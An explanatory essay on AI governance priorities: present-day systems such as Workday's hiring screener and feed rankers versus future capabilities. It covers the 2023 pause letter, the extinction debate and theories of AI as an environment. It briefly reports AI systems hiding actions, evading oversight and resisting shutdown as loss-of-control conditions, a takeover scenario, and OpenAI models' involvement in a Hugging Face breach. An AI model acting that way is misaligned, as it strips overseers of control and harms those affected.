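# Should AI governance target systems already in daily life or future capabilities?

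## What is the disagreement about?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to try to control how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. People who work on it disagree about what it should address first. Some would start with the systems that already sort job applications, rank news feeds and answer questions. Others want rules in place before AI systems gain abilities that could cause irreversible damage.

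A court case in California shows the kind of problem that concerns people who want AI governance to focus on systems already in use. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that the US company's software for handling job applications discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of the case. Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

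A model that cannot do anything catastrophic today might be able to next year. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, experts judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. For that to change, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Nobody can sue over a system that has not harmed anyone, and a lawsuit would be no use after the worst outcome.

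An embedded AI system is one already in routine use in daily life or in institutions, such as Workday's screener, a feed ranker or a chatbot. A future capability is something AI systems cannot yet do reliably or at all, but that people expect to matter if the systems become able to do it. Anticipatory regulation means rules that lawmakers make before a capability or harm has appeared, based on what they expect.

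### What a rule covers and when it acts

Arguments about AI rules often confuse the question of which systems a rule covers with the question of whether it acts before or after harm. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, on matters as different as deepfakes and rogue AI. The media call all these bills "AI legislation", a term that Curl and Rozenshtein think is too imprecise to be useful (*Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). They would sort the bills by the harm at issue, the design of the measure and the actor it targets. They treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a design question that arises with every kind of harm.

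Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | The rule acts before harm | The rule acts after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded AI system** | Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024: impact assessments for high-risk systems, including hiring tools | A discrimination suit such as *Mobley v. Workday* |
| **Future capability** | A pause on training models above a set level of power, as proposed in 2023 | A duty on developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents |

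Rules for ordinary AI systems can take effect before the systems are used. For example, a legislature can require a vendor to test a hiring tool for discrimination before any employer uses it, without having to forecast what AI will do in 2030. Colorado's law takes roughly this approach. A company that develops a high-risk system must take "reasonable care" that it doesn't discriminate against the people it is used on, and the law also calls for risk management programmes and impact assessments. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, the state had delayed the law's provisions until at least June, so they could not yet judge its effect.

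A law like Colorado's is preventive but not strictly anticipatory. It applies before a particular applicant is harmed, but its drafters were responding to a kind of harm already on record. Curl and Rozenshtein say policymakers and technologists have known about biased AI for nearly a decade. Lawmakers may write a rule long before it takes effect in a given case, and "acting early" can refer to either the writing or the effect.

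Mobley's lawsuit addresses the same sort of system, but only after the alleged harm. The plaintiffs in the age claim rely on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which Congress passed long before anyone sold AI screening software. This route needs no new legislation, but it is slow. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims. The hearing on whether applicants may sue as a class is not until March 2027, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026). More than three years into the case, the parties still dispute whether the software scored the applicants at all, so harm described as "present" has not always been proven.

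Incident reporting lets governments respond after the event to capabilities that do not exist yet. Lawmakers write a rule now that requires a developer to tell the government if something serious happens with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, defends the idea by arguing that companies know far more about the technology than governments do. Real incidents can also settle disagreements that argument has not.

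### From a blind spot to an open quarrel

The complaint that future machines get too much attention is older than ChatGPT. Crawford and Calo made it in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), published in *Nature* the week the White House released a report on the future of AI, based on workshops they had helped to organise. Physicians were already using AI to guide diagnoses, lenders to decide on loans and employers to choose staff, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing how these systems affect people over time.

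Crawford and Calo illustrated the research they wanted with a machine-learning system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, which were used to train the system. Understanding the error requires knowing the hospital's routines as well as the software. Crawford and Calo called for this kind of "social-systems analysis" at every stage from conception to regulation, before AI was built further into the infrastructure of everyday life.

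The argument became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence of risk.

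Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the open letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They pointed to exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few hands, and accused the letter's signatories of fearmongering about imaginary digital minds. On the same day, 31 March, Future of Life Institute staff published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), where they explained that the pause did not extend to systems already on the market. They also called present harms "deeply concerning" and said that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

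The two sides disagreed over which systems should come first and whether future ones were worth discussing. They agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both wanted ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and both wanted some measures that act before harm and some that act after it. The letter's signatories asked for auditing and certification, and for liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and colleagues asked that companies disclose their training data and model architectures, and that they be accountable for their products' outputs.

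No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from stopping. By then the dispute had moved on to extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

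Critics were suspicious of the executives' involvement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the following day, argued that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. Nature's editors joined the criticism in June with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They worried that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which benefits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that company executives and technologists, a homogeneous group, were dominating the conversation while other communities were left out. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July in *Nature and the Machines*, describing critics who want to push existential risk aside "or into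 the distant future".

### The argument in 2026

Governments took up safety at the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, then moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes. Meanwhile, many capabilities once considered future ones arrived. Models far more capable than GPT-4 are in everyday use, many of them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

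Recent US government actions make the two rows of the table harder to keep apart. The legal publication Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Officials were treating commercial products that were ready for ordinary customers, or already available to them, as a matter of national security. They had no law designed for this purpose. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, describes "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The Civitas Institute, a US think tank, argues that the president has no legal basis for vetting models before release.

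The camps have become harder to tell apart, as have the categories. After AI models from OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, rejected voluntary industry pledges as a substitute for government action. In 2023 one would have expected the demand for government action to come from people worried about rogue AI, but consumer advocates are now making it too.

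The extinction debate reached the general public in September, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed the warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Americans had been growing more negative about AI well before that because of jobs, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but the bill had no cosponsors in September, according to the trade publication Forkast. Sceptics remain unconvinced, and Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves a "digital demon that kills us all".

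### Who holds which view

Those who put systems already in daily life first hold that AI already makes or shapes consequential decisions and that institutions are failing to manage it. Gebru and colleagues take this position, as do Grossman and Shafiabady. *No need to wait for the future*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, takes it too. In *8 myths that are sabotaging modern AI governance*, Shafiabady calls the idea that AI is a future problem perhaps the most damaging myth. Some in this camp hold the environment view, that AI is part of the surroundings that shape social life rather than a tool people pick up or an agent yet to come.

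Others put future capabilities first because they think preparation has to start before the danger is visible. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive, because they will need years to build the capacity to handle it. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) says measures such as the EU's AI Act leave a gap because they mainly target immediate risks. The signatories of the pause letter also put future capabilities first when it came to what to do next, although its organisers said present harms matter too.

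A third group would address current and future risks together. Brauner and Chan write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise spoke of confronting the danger from future AI while dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. As stated, this position is close to what the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote in their FAQ, and the difference is mainly in which measures people work on.

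Others think existing law is enough for most purposes. A few concerns about AI require AI-specific regulation, "but most do not", according to *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) by ITIF, a US technology policy think tank. Forkast reported that in September 2026 the G20 countries were also leaning towards existing regulatory channels.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't fit neatly into any of these groups. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. Someone who accepts that comparison can still want strong rules, but will expect different problems.

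### Timing, scope and priority

These positions lead to different answers about when to act, whom to regulate and what to do first. Timing covers both when lawmakers write a rule and when it takes effect. Lawmakers who act early have to guess at a technology's effects, but if they wait until the effects are known, the technology may be hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

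A rule's scope is the range of systems, harms and people it covers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each customer turns on and configures the screening features itself. A rule on hiring tools therefore has to specify whether the vendor, the employer or both are responsible when an applicant is rejected. The pause proposed in 2023 would have applied to the few laboratories able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute's staff called "a very small pool of actors". Regulators would have far fewer people to supervise under such a rule, but it would not help applicants rejected by software already in use.

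Priority is about what gets money, staff and legislative time when there isn't enough for everything. It causes the sharpest conflict because a parliament can pass a second law more easily than a regulator can find a second team of engineers. The Brookings commentary recommends that policymakers understand the existential threat but spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, given "increasingly limited resources". Many critics go further, claiming that attention to catastrophic future risks reduces attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

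## What does it mean to call AI an environment?

People who call AI an environment argue from what AI is, before counting any harms. Even if they are right, whether that settles which systems governments should deal with first depends on what "environment" means, and writers on AI use the word loosely.

### From tool to environment

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner thought the usual picture of tools left out how technologies structure what people do. A robot on a factory floor raises output, but it also changes what counts as work there. In the usual picture, a person "picks up a tool, uses it, and puts it down". The tool matters while someone is using it, and the only moral question is what the user does with it, since the same knife can slice bread or stab a passer-by.

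Winner's most everyday example is a student who told him that a term paper would be late because it had "crashed". Winner thought the paper's argument had collapsed, but the student meant that the computer had crashed. Winner realised that he would have to learn a new kind of excuse and when to accept it. In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), an earlier version of the same chapter, he complained that people "willingly sleepwalk" through such changes.

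Infrastructure is something people rely on without noticing it. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that nothing is infrastructure for everyone, so one should ask when something becomes infrastructure, and for whom. For example, a plumber works on the same water pipes that a cook uses without thinking about them.

Star and Ruhleder had watched one system fail to make the change. The Worm Community System was software for sharing data among about 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode. They interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead. Similarly, an AI program that transcribes consultations may be a novelty in one clinic and the only way anyone writes notes in another.

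Calling AI an environment means that it sets which options people have and how they meet one another, as well as helping them do what they already intended. This affects even people who never use AI. In a town without pavements, someone who has no car has fewer places to go and fewer chances to run into a neighbour. Opting out of an environment is harder than putting away a tool, because everyone else has adapted to it.

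Media theorists described earlier technologies as environments. McLuhan (1964), in *The Medium is the Message*, held that the consequences of a medium come from "the new scale that is introduced into our affairs". He also wrote, in a passage reproduced on the university web page *Dr. Marshall McLuhan*, that understanding social change requires knowledge of "the way media work as environments". Neil Postman turned the idea into a field called media ecology, which the media scholar Strate defines in a set of slides as the study of media as environments.

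Postman meant "ecology" in the biologist's sense. In a passage quoted by the blogger bbowman (2024), he points out that removing the caterpillars from a habitat creates a new habitat, in which the conditions for survival have changed for everything else. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later used the term "infosphere" for the whole environment of information that people share with their machines.

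These accounts explain why someone might call AI an environment, but not which AI systems the word fits. Two more recent accounts describe the mechanism more precisely.

### Lazar's algorithmic intermediaries

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes social relations as stable patterns of communication and interaction between people, such as friends, buyers and sellers, or strangers who contribute to the same public argument. He reasons that anything that carries the communication making up a relation is itself part of that relation. He calls the computational systems that do this algorithmic intermediaries. His examples include Facebook, Amazon, Uber, search engines, email and ChatGPT.

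An algorithmic intermediary monitors the dealings that pass through it and changes them as they happen. It can promote one seller over another, suggest a new contact or hold back a message. A telephone wire, by contrast, carries conversation without responding to what people say. Because of this difference, Lazar thinks it is wrong to picture a network of passive pipes.

The people who run such a system have power over its users, because they can bury a post or shut someone out of a market. Users also gain power over one another. Lazar thinks that many of the harms of online life, perhaps most, come from other people, such as harassers and fraudsters, and that the intermediary gives them the means and the incentive to do harm. Over time, these changes in how people deal with one another change markets, friendships and politics.

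Lazar contrasts this with law, which usually governs people's relations from outside, whereas an intermediary's power works within those relations. A legislature can forbid groping and punish those who do it, but in Horizons, its virtual world, Meta put an invisible boundary around each user's avatar so that nobody can get close enough to grope another user.

Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago, in *Othello*, watches two people, learns what they believe and distorts what passes between them, but he can only do this to a few people at a time. Language and custom shape the relations of millions, but no one can rewrite them at will. Lazar's central observation is that algorithmic intermediaries can reach as many people as a custom does and adapt as a schemer does. Mark Zuckerberg could decide to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts on Facebook, and the change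 affected an enormous number of relationships at once.

Since this amounts to governing people, Lazar argues that it isn't enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. He also asks what the power is for, how its holders use it and who gave them the right. He holds that good ends don't excuse a secret or arbitrary procedure, and that even a good procedure doesn't give anyone the right to rule. His example of the last point is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no authority to govern because a company created it unilaterally. Authority would have to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

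He applies the same test to AI companies' efforts to align their models with human values. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb may serve a good end, but the company has still decided by itself, and largely in private, what its users may ask for.

Lazar does not want to abolish this power, because he thinks people won't give up the benefits and an intermediary is often better placed than a court to stop users from preying on one another. But he worries about how easily it escapes challenge. Law, by contrast, has to be public, because people can't obey rules they have never heard of, and they can break a law in protest. Lazar calls these features "accidental virtues" because nobody has to add them. To show what happens without them, he imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where the designers have removed every forbidden option. Its residents never need to know the rules and cannot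 disobey them, but one can still ask what gives the designers the right to impose them.

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen argues in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023) that this is less new than Lazar implies, because law also removes options without forbidding anything. When an option does not exist, no one has to threaten people with punishment for taking it. In the United States, for example, married women could not keep property in their own names well into the 1880s, because the law defined a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. Women could not get credit in their own names until 1974.

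Jørgensen also doubts that software controls everything it affects. Some options, such as marriage or a credit record, exist only because an institution recognises them, and whoever runs the institution can withhold them completely. Speech is much harder to block. When Chinese censors suppressed criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters online got past the filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good" and "yes".

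This objection seems right, but it hardly weakens the environment view. It means law was already part of the environment, and people have experience forcing changes in how it distributes options. It does, however, weaken any argument that AI systems in use deserve attention first because nobody has held this kind of power before.

### Farrell and Shalizi's social technology

Lazar starts from power, while Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, start from information. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a social technology, a systematic means of reorganising relations among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. No one can keep track of millions of people and transactions in full, so large societies rely on summaries. A price condenses a great deal of information about who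 can make something and who wants it, and a census category condenses information about a population.

Each summary is "lossy", meaning that it discards detail that can't be recovered. Such a simplified picture is called a coarse-graining. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that distant buyers would know roughly what they were getting. Honest traders benefited, but the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade, and the farmers who had sold it to them lost out. Many farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked like a technicality.

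A large language model is this kind of summary, made from a vast body of text. The political consequences depend on what the summary leaves out and who gains from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to face the same difficulty as the farmers. A person may know that an AI system is treating them badly but have no words for what it leaves out, particularly because even the engineers often can't say what the model's internal categories represent.

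Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, illustrate how a summary reorganises relations among people with the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. They describe this person as dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. As in a market, the participants never meet.

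Farrell and Shalizi's longest example is government offices. The branches of the US armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department runs a programme to agree on terms. Language models are very good at translating between jargons, so they could save a lot of work. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, which a smooth translation would hide until something went wrong.

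They are just as doubtful that AI will give perfect control to whoever is at the top. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leadership switched to reports written by a language model, officials could doctor the documents the model draws on.

Another problem is that engineers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. A clerk who meets an odd case can use it to rethink what the policy is for, but software that sorts cases will usually apply the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. The resulting errors are likely to harm people in unusual circumstances or from groups that the training data barely covers. More capable models make fewer such errors, but Farrell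 and Shalizi's point is about how the errors are distributed, so it would still hold for a much better model.

A legislator could finish the essay with a better sense of what to look for and still not know what to do. The essay partly acknowledges this weakness. It makes no predictions, and it notes that complex description is more likely to be accurate than a stylised argument but is often far less useful.

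### Hard cases

On Lazar's account, which gives the stricter test, a system is an environment if people interact through it and it adjusts those interactions as they happen. The ordinary sense of the word gives a looser test, under which a system is an environment if it sets the options of people who can't easily do without it. Some systems pass one test but not the other.

A social media feed passes both tests. It determines which of the people a user follows they hear from that day, it adapts to what the user does, and it may be the only place where a politician or a small business can reach the same audience. The measured effects of feeds on their users are a separate question.

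A system can be part of the environment without giving a regulator much reason to care. A spam filter, for example, passes the strict test. Lazar lists email among his intermediaries because software scans and filters it. The filter stands between a sender and a recipient, and most people forget about it until an important message, such as a job offer, goes missing. They can usually find the message in the junk folder, and on most days very little depends on the filter.

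Warehouse scheduling software passes the stricter test if it assigns and reassigns shifts in response to what workers do. Lazar includes the software that monitors Amazon's warehouse staff, even though it isn't an online platform, and scheduling software stands between managers and workers in the same way. A roster that a manager types into a spreadsheet does not pass. Scheduling software passes the looser test more clearly, because workers can't stop using it without leaving the job.

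A credit score fails the strict test. Lazar excludes models that help a judge decide on bail or that flag a child as being at risk of abuse, because they supply analysis for a human decision and don't carry communication between people. A score that a loan officer reads is much the same. But a credit score passes the looser test, because it helps determine who can borrow, and credit is one of Jørgensen's examples of an option that exists only when an institution grants it. Lazar's category is therefore too narrow for the environment view, since it leaves out some of the decisions that critics of embedded AI systems care about most.

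Hiring software like Workday's passes the strict test if it turns applicants away before an employer has looked at them, because it then stands between applicants and the employer. If it only gives a recruiter a number to consider, it is closer to the bail model.

A chatbot that someone consults every day is the hardest case. It clearly counts as an environment when it drafts or summarises messages between people, but a private conversation with it involves no obvious second person. Lazar answers that a relation with a bot is, for now, really a relation with the people who design it or steer the company behind it, though he allows that this may not last. Farrell and colleagues would point to the people who wrote the training text. That seems a weak relation, since those writers don't know about it and can't reply, and someone reading an old library book has a similar relation to its writer.

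Star and Ruhleder's question gives a better reason to count a chatbot used daily as an environment. Someone who relies on it for work, advice and news has arranged part of their life around it, and the company can change its answers overnight. For someone who asks it for a recipe once a month, the same chatbot is a tool.

### Agents and actors

The best-known alternative to the environment view is that AI systems may become agents with their own goals. In his newsletter essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell traces this idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. The idea's recent form is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until humans lose control of the systems.

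Farrell replies that the world has been going through a slow version of this upheaval since the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies are already vast systems that no one fully controls and that can crush individuals without intending anything. He is also dissatisfied with the "normal technology" view, which he thinks leaves the social consequences largely unaddressed.

Farrell and colleagues go further and call it a basic misconception to treat large models as intelligent agents. In their view, such models are no more agents than library card catalogues were. They accept that an artificial system could in principle perceive a changing world, revise its beliefs and set itself new goals, but in March 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from this. The comparison with a card catalogue fits less well now, because many of the models in everyday use work as agents,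 and some of OpenAI's were involved in the Hugging Face breach. It is still true that a model's knowledge comes from other people, but we can't infer from this what the model can do with it.

Something can be both an agent and part of an environment, as a wolf is to a deer. A company is a social technology by Farrell and Shalizi's definition, and companies pursue goals. Lazar similarly holds that the most advanced AI systems sometimes exercise power themselves, when they make decisions that their designers could not foresee or control, though he adds that this does not make them morally responsible.

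Another rival view is that some AI systems are already actors in society, even without goals or consciousness. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating them as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. A fraud detector that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account would count.

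They explicitly reject describing AI as an environment, writing that "media is an environment, not a participant". An environment has no clear edges, and nobody can attribute a decision to it, but a particular AI system has identifiable boundaries and produces distinct outputs, so people can contest or regulate it. This is a fair criticism of Postman's claim that a new technology changes everything, although it has less force against Lazar, who also insists that someone can be held to account for an intermediary.

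The actor view also has a drawback, since an employer or vendor may find it easier to say that the hiring software made the decision. Gebru and colleagues had this in mind in 2023 when they traced the harms of AI to the acts of people and corporations. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues answer that their claim is about how AI functions in institutions and doesn't imply personhood or moral agency. They want to close gaps in responsibility. Even so, it seems safer for a court to begin by asking who installed the software and who can switch it off.

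The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. On their account, one of the qualities that makes a system an actor is that organisations rebuild their procedures around it until removing it becomes very disruptive. That quality also fits Star and Ruhleder's concept of infrastructure.

### Is the idea too broad for law?

A statute can't regulate "the environment of social life", and loose talk about surroundings can take the place of analysis. Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, criticized Postman on these grounds, arguing that ecology as a metaphor can get in the way of properly ecological thinking about communication. Pramod's *Why governing AI means governing cognition*, on the World Economic Forum's website, is a recent example. It moves from the claim that language models have become infrastructure to the conclusion that institutions must govern them as "societal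 systems". Few would oppose her call for transparency and clear accountability, but a regulator would still need to know which systems she means and what their owners must do.

*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of description. A hyperobject is something so spread out in space and time that no one can see all of it, such as global warming. The essay argues that if AI is a hyperobject, we are inside it, and conventional regulation won't work because it needs an object that a regulator can observe and control from outside. It proposes building rules into the technology, for example through smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

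That conclusion doesn't follow. By the essay's own account, regulators can easily target any particular AI codebase or model in use, and law normally works on particular things. Environmental law limits what comes out of a given chimney and decides who may sell a given pesticide, rather than regulating "the environment" as a whole. The idea of an environment explains why the chimney is the neighbours' business. Calling AI an environment could similarly prompt lawmakers to consider the people whose options the software changes, as well as the customer who bought it, while they still draft rules case by case.

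Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects to the term "AI" itself. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that the label is too vague to govern. He argues that what people call AI grew out of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, and that every problem they blame on it arose earlier in the history of computing. He concludes that AI governance "is just digital governance". To govern AI as such, a state would need some control over chips, data, cloud services and software in general, which would seriously harm free expression and competition.

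Lazar's list of intermediaries supports part of this. It includes blockchains and cloud services, and he notes that his analysis extends to systems that few people would call AI. If a system matters because it adapts the interactions it mediates, a legal boundary around "AI" may fall in the wrong place. But an old problem can become much larger. Employers discriminated before they had screening software, but a single product used by thousands of employers can repeat one error across all of them. A legislature can accept Mueller's history and still regulate hiring software without trying to govern all of computing. Mueller's argument is also least useful where a future capability creates a problem that earlier computing did not.

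Mueller, like the hyperobjects essay, describes AI as part of something vast that surrounds us. He argues from this for restraint, while Pramod wants public institutions to take on more, so people can agree on the description and still disagree about policy.

### From description to priority

The argument from "AI is an environment" to "govern what exists first" sounds natural, and people seldom set it out in full. A fair reconstruction, using Lazar's account of power, goes like this:

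1. AI systems in use are part of the environment in which people deal with one another.
2. Whoever controls part of that environment has power over the people in it, and this power needs justified ends, proper procedure and authority.
3. Companies now hold much of this power without meeting those conditions.
4. So governments should act on the AI systems in use.
5. So governments should act on them before they prepare for future capabilities.

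The first claim is descriptive, and the hard cases suggest it holds for many systems but not all. The second is a moral claim that most supporters of democracy would probably accept in some form. The third is partly factual, and whether it is true varies from one company to another. Together, these three claims support the fourth well, provided that governments can intervene without making things worse.

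The fifth claim does not follow from the first four, because none of them compares systems in use with future ones. A person could accept all four and still believe that a regulator's next ten engineers should go first to preventing a possible catastrophe in 2029. The argument needs the further premise that unjustified power today outweighs whatever early preparation could prevent.

The rival descriptions of AI don't settle what to govern first either. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI has become an actor, and they want checks and balances for systems already operating. Someone who thinks models are becoming agents could still judge that dangerous ones are decades away and that hiring software should come first. What AI is and what to govern first are largely separate questions, though people's answers to them tend to be correlated.

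Environments also change, which further weakens the inference. Postman argued that adding one species to a habitat alters the conditions for all the others. By that reasoning, a new capability that spreads through an AI-filled society could matter more than it would if AI were an isolated tool. Lazar remarks that companies can put an algorithmic intermediary in front of billions of people almost at once, and that basic research now reaches users within weeks. Star and Ruhleder observed that every infrastructure inherits the limits of what came before it, which they call the inertia of the installed base. If an environment is hard to change once people depend on it, that is as much a reason to examine what companies are about to add as to repair what is already there.

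Defenders of the inference can try to fill this gap in three ways. They can argue that early rules would be guesswork because nobody can foresee future capabilities well enough to govern them. They can argue, as Farrell and colleagues do, that talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from the problems at hand. Or they can try to show that the systems in use are already doing so much damage that waiting would be indefensible. Each of these is an empirical claim, and calling AI an environment does not establish any of them.

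## What are AI systems in daily use known to do to people?

Researchers can check whether AI systems already in daily use are doing serious harm, and the results vary widely by domain. Experiments on social media feeds found small effects, while a parliamentary inquiry and one hospital's records revealed much more serious failures.

### How many people use AI

In May 2026, 65% of US adults said in an Elon University poll that they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). The Pew Research Center reported in June that only 49% used chatbots at all, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Weekly use should be lower than overall use, so the gap probably comes from how the pollsters found people or worded the question.

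The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports US Census Bureau data from June 2025, when 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The most common purpose was finding information (35%), followed by coming up with ideas (23%), work (21%) and school (12%). Only 4.5% had used AI instead of hiring a person. Use rose with income, from 40% in households earning under $25,000 to 77% in those earning $150,000 or more.

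News is still a minor use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call it their main source. Press Gazette (2026) notes that the share is not rising in the UK and the US.

All these figures depend on people knowing and remembering that they have used AI. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries above Google's search results, more than use chatbots. Presumably few of those readers set out to consult an AI. Surveys are even less useful for studying hiring software, because most applicants can't know whether a program screened them.

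### Social media feeds

A feed ranker puts posts in order, usually by predicting which ones a user will click on, like or reply to. Critics fear that this ranking favours hostile posts and makes people dislike their political opponents more. Researchers call this dislike affective polarisation and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

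Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X without the company's help. They describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, an early version of a paper that Science published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it had at least four.

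The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without any changes, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

In an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference did not show up in the survey after the experiment. The researchers detected no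 change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted.

This experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Also, all the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there.

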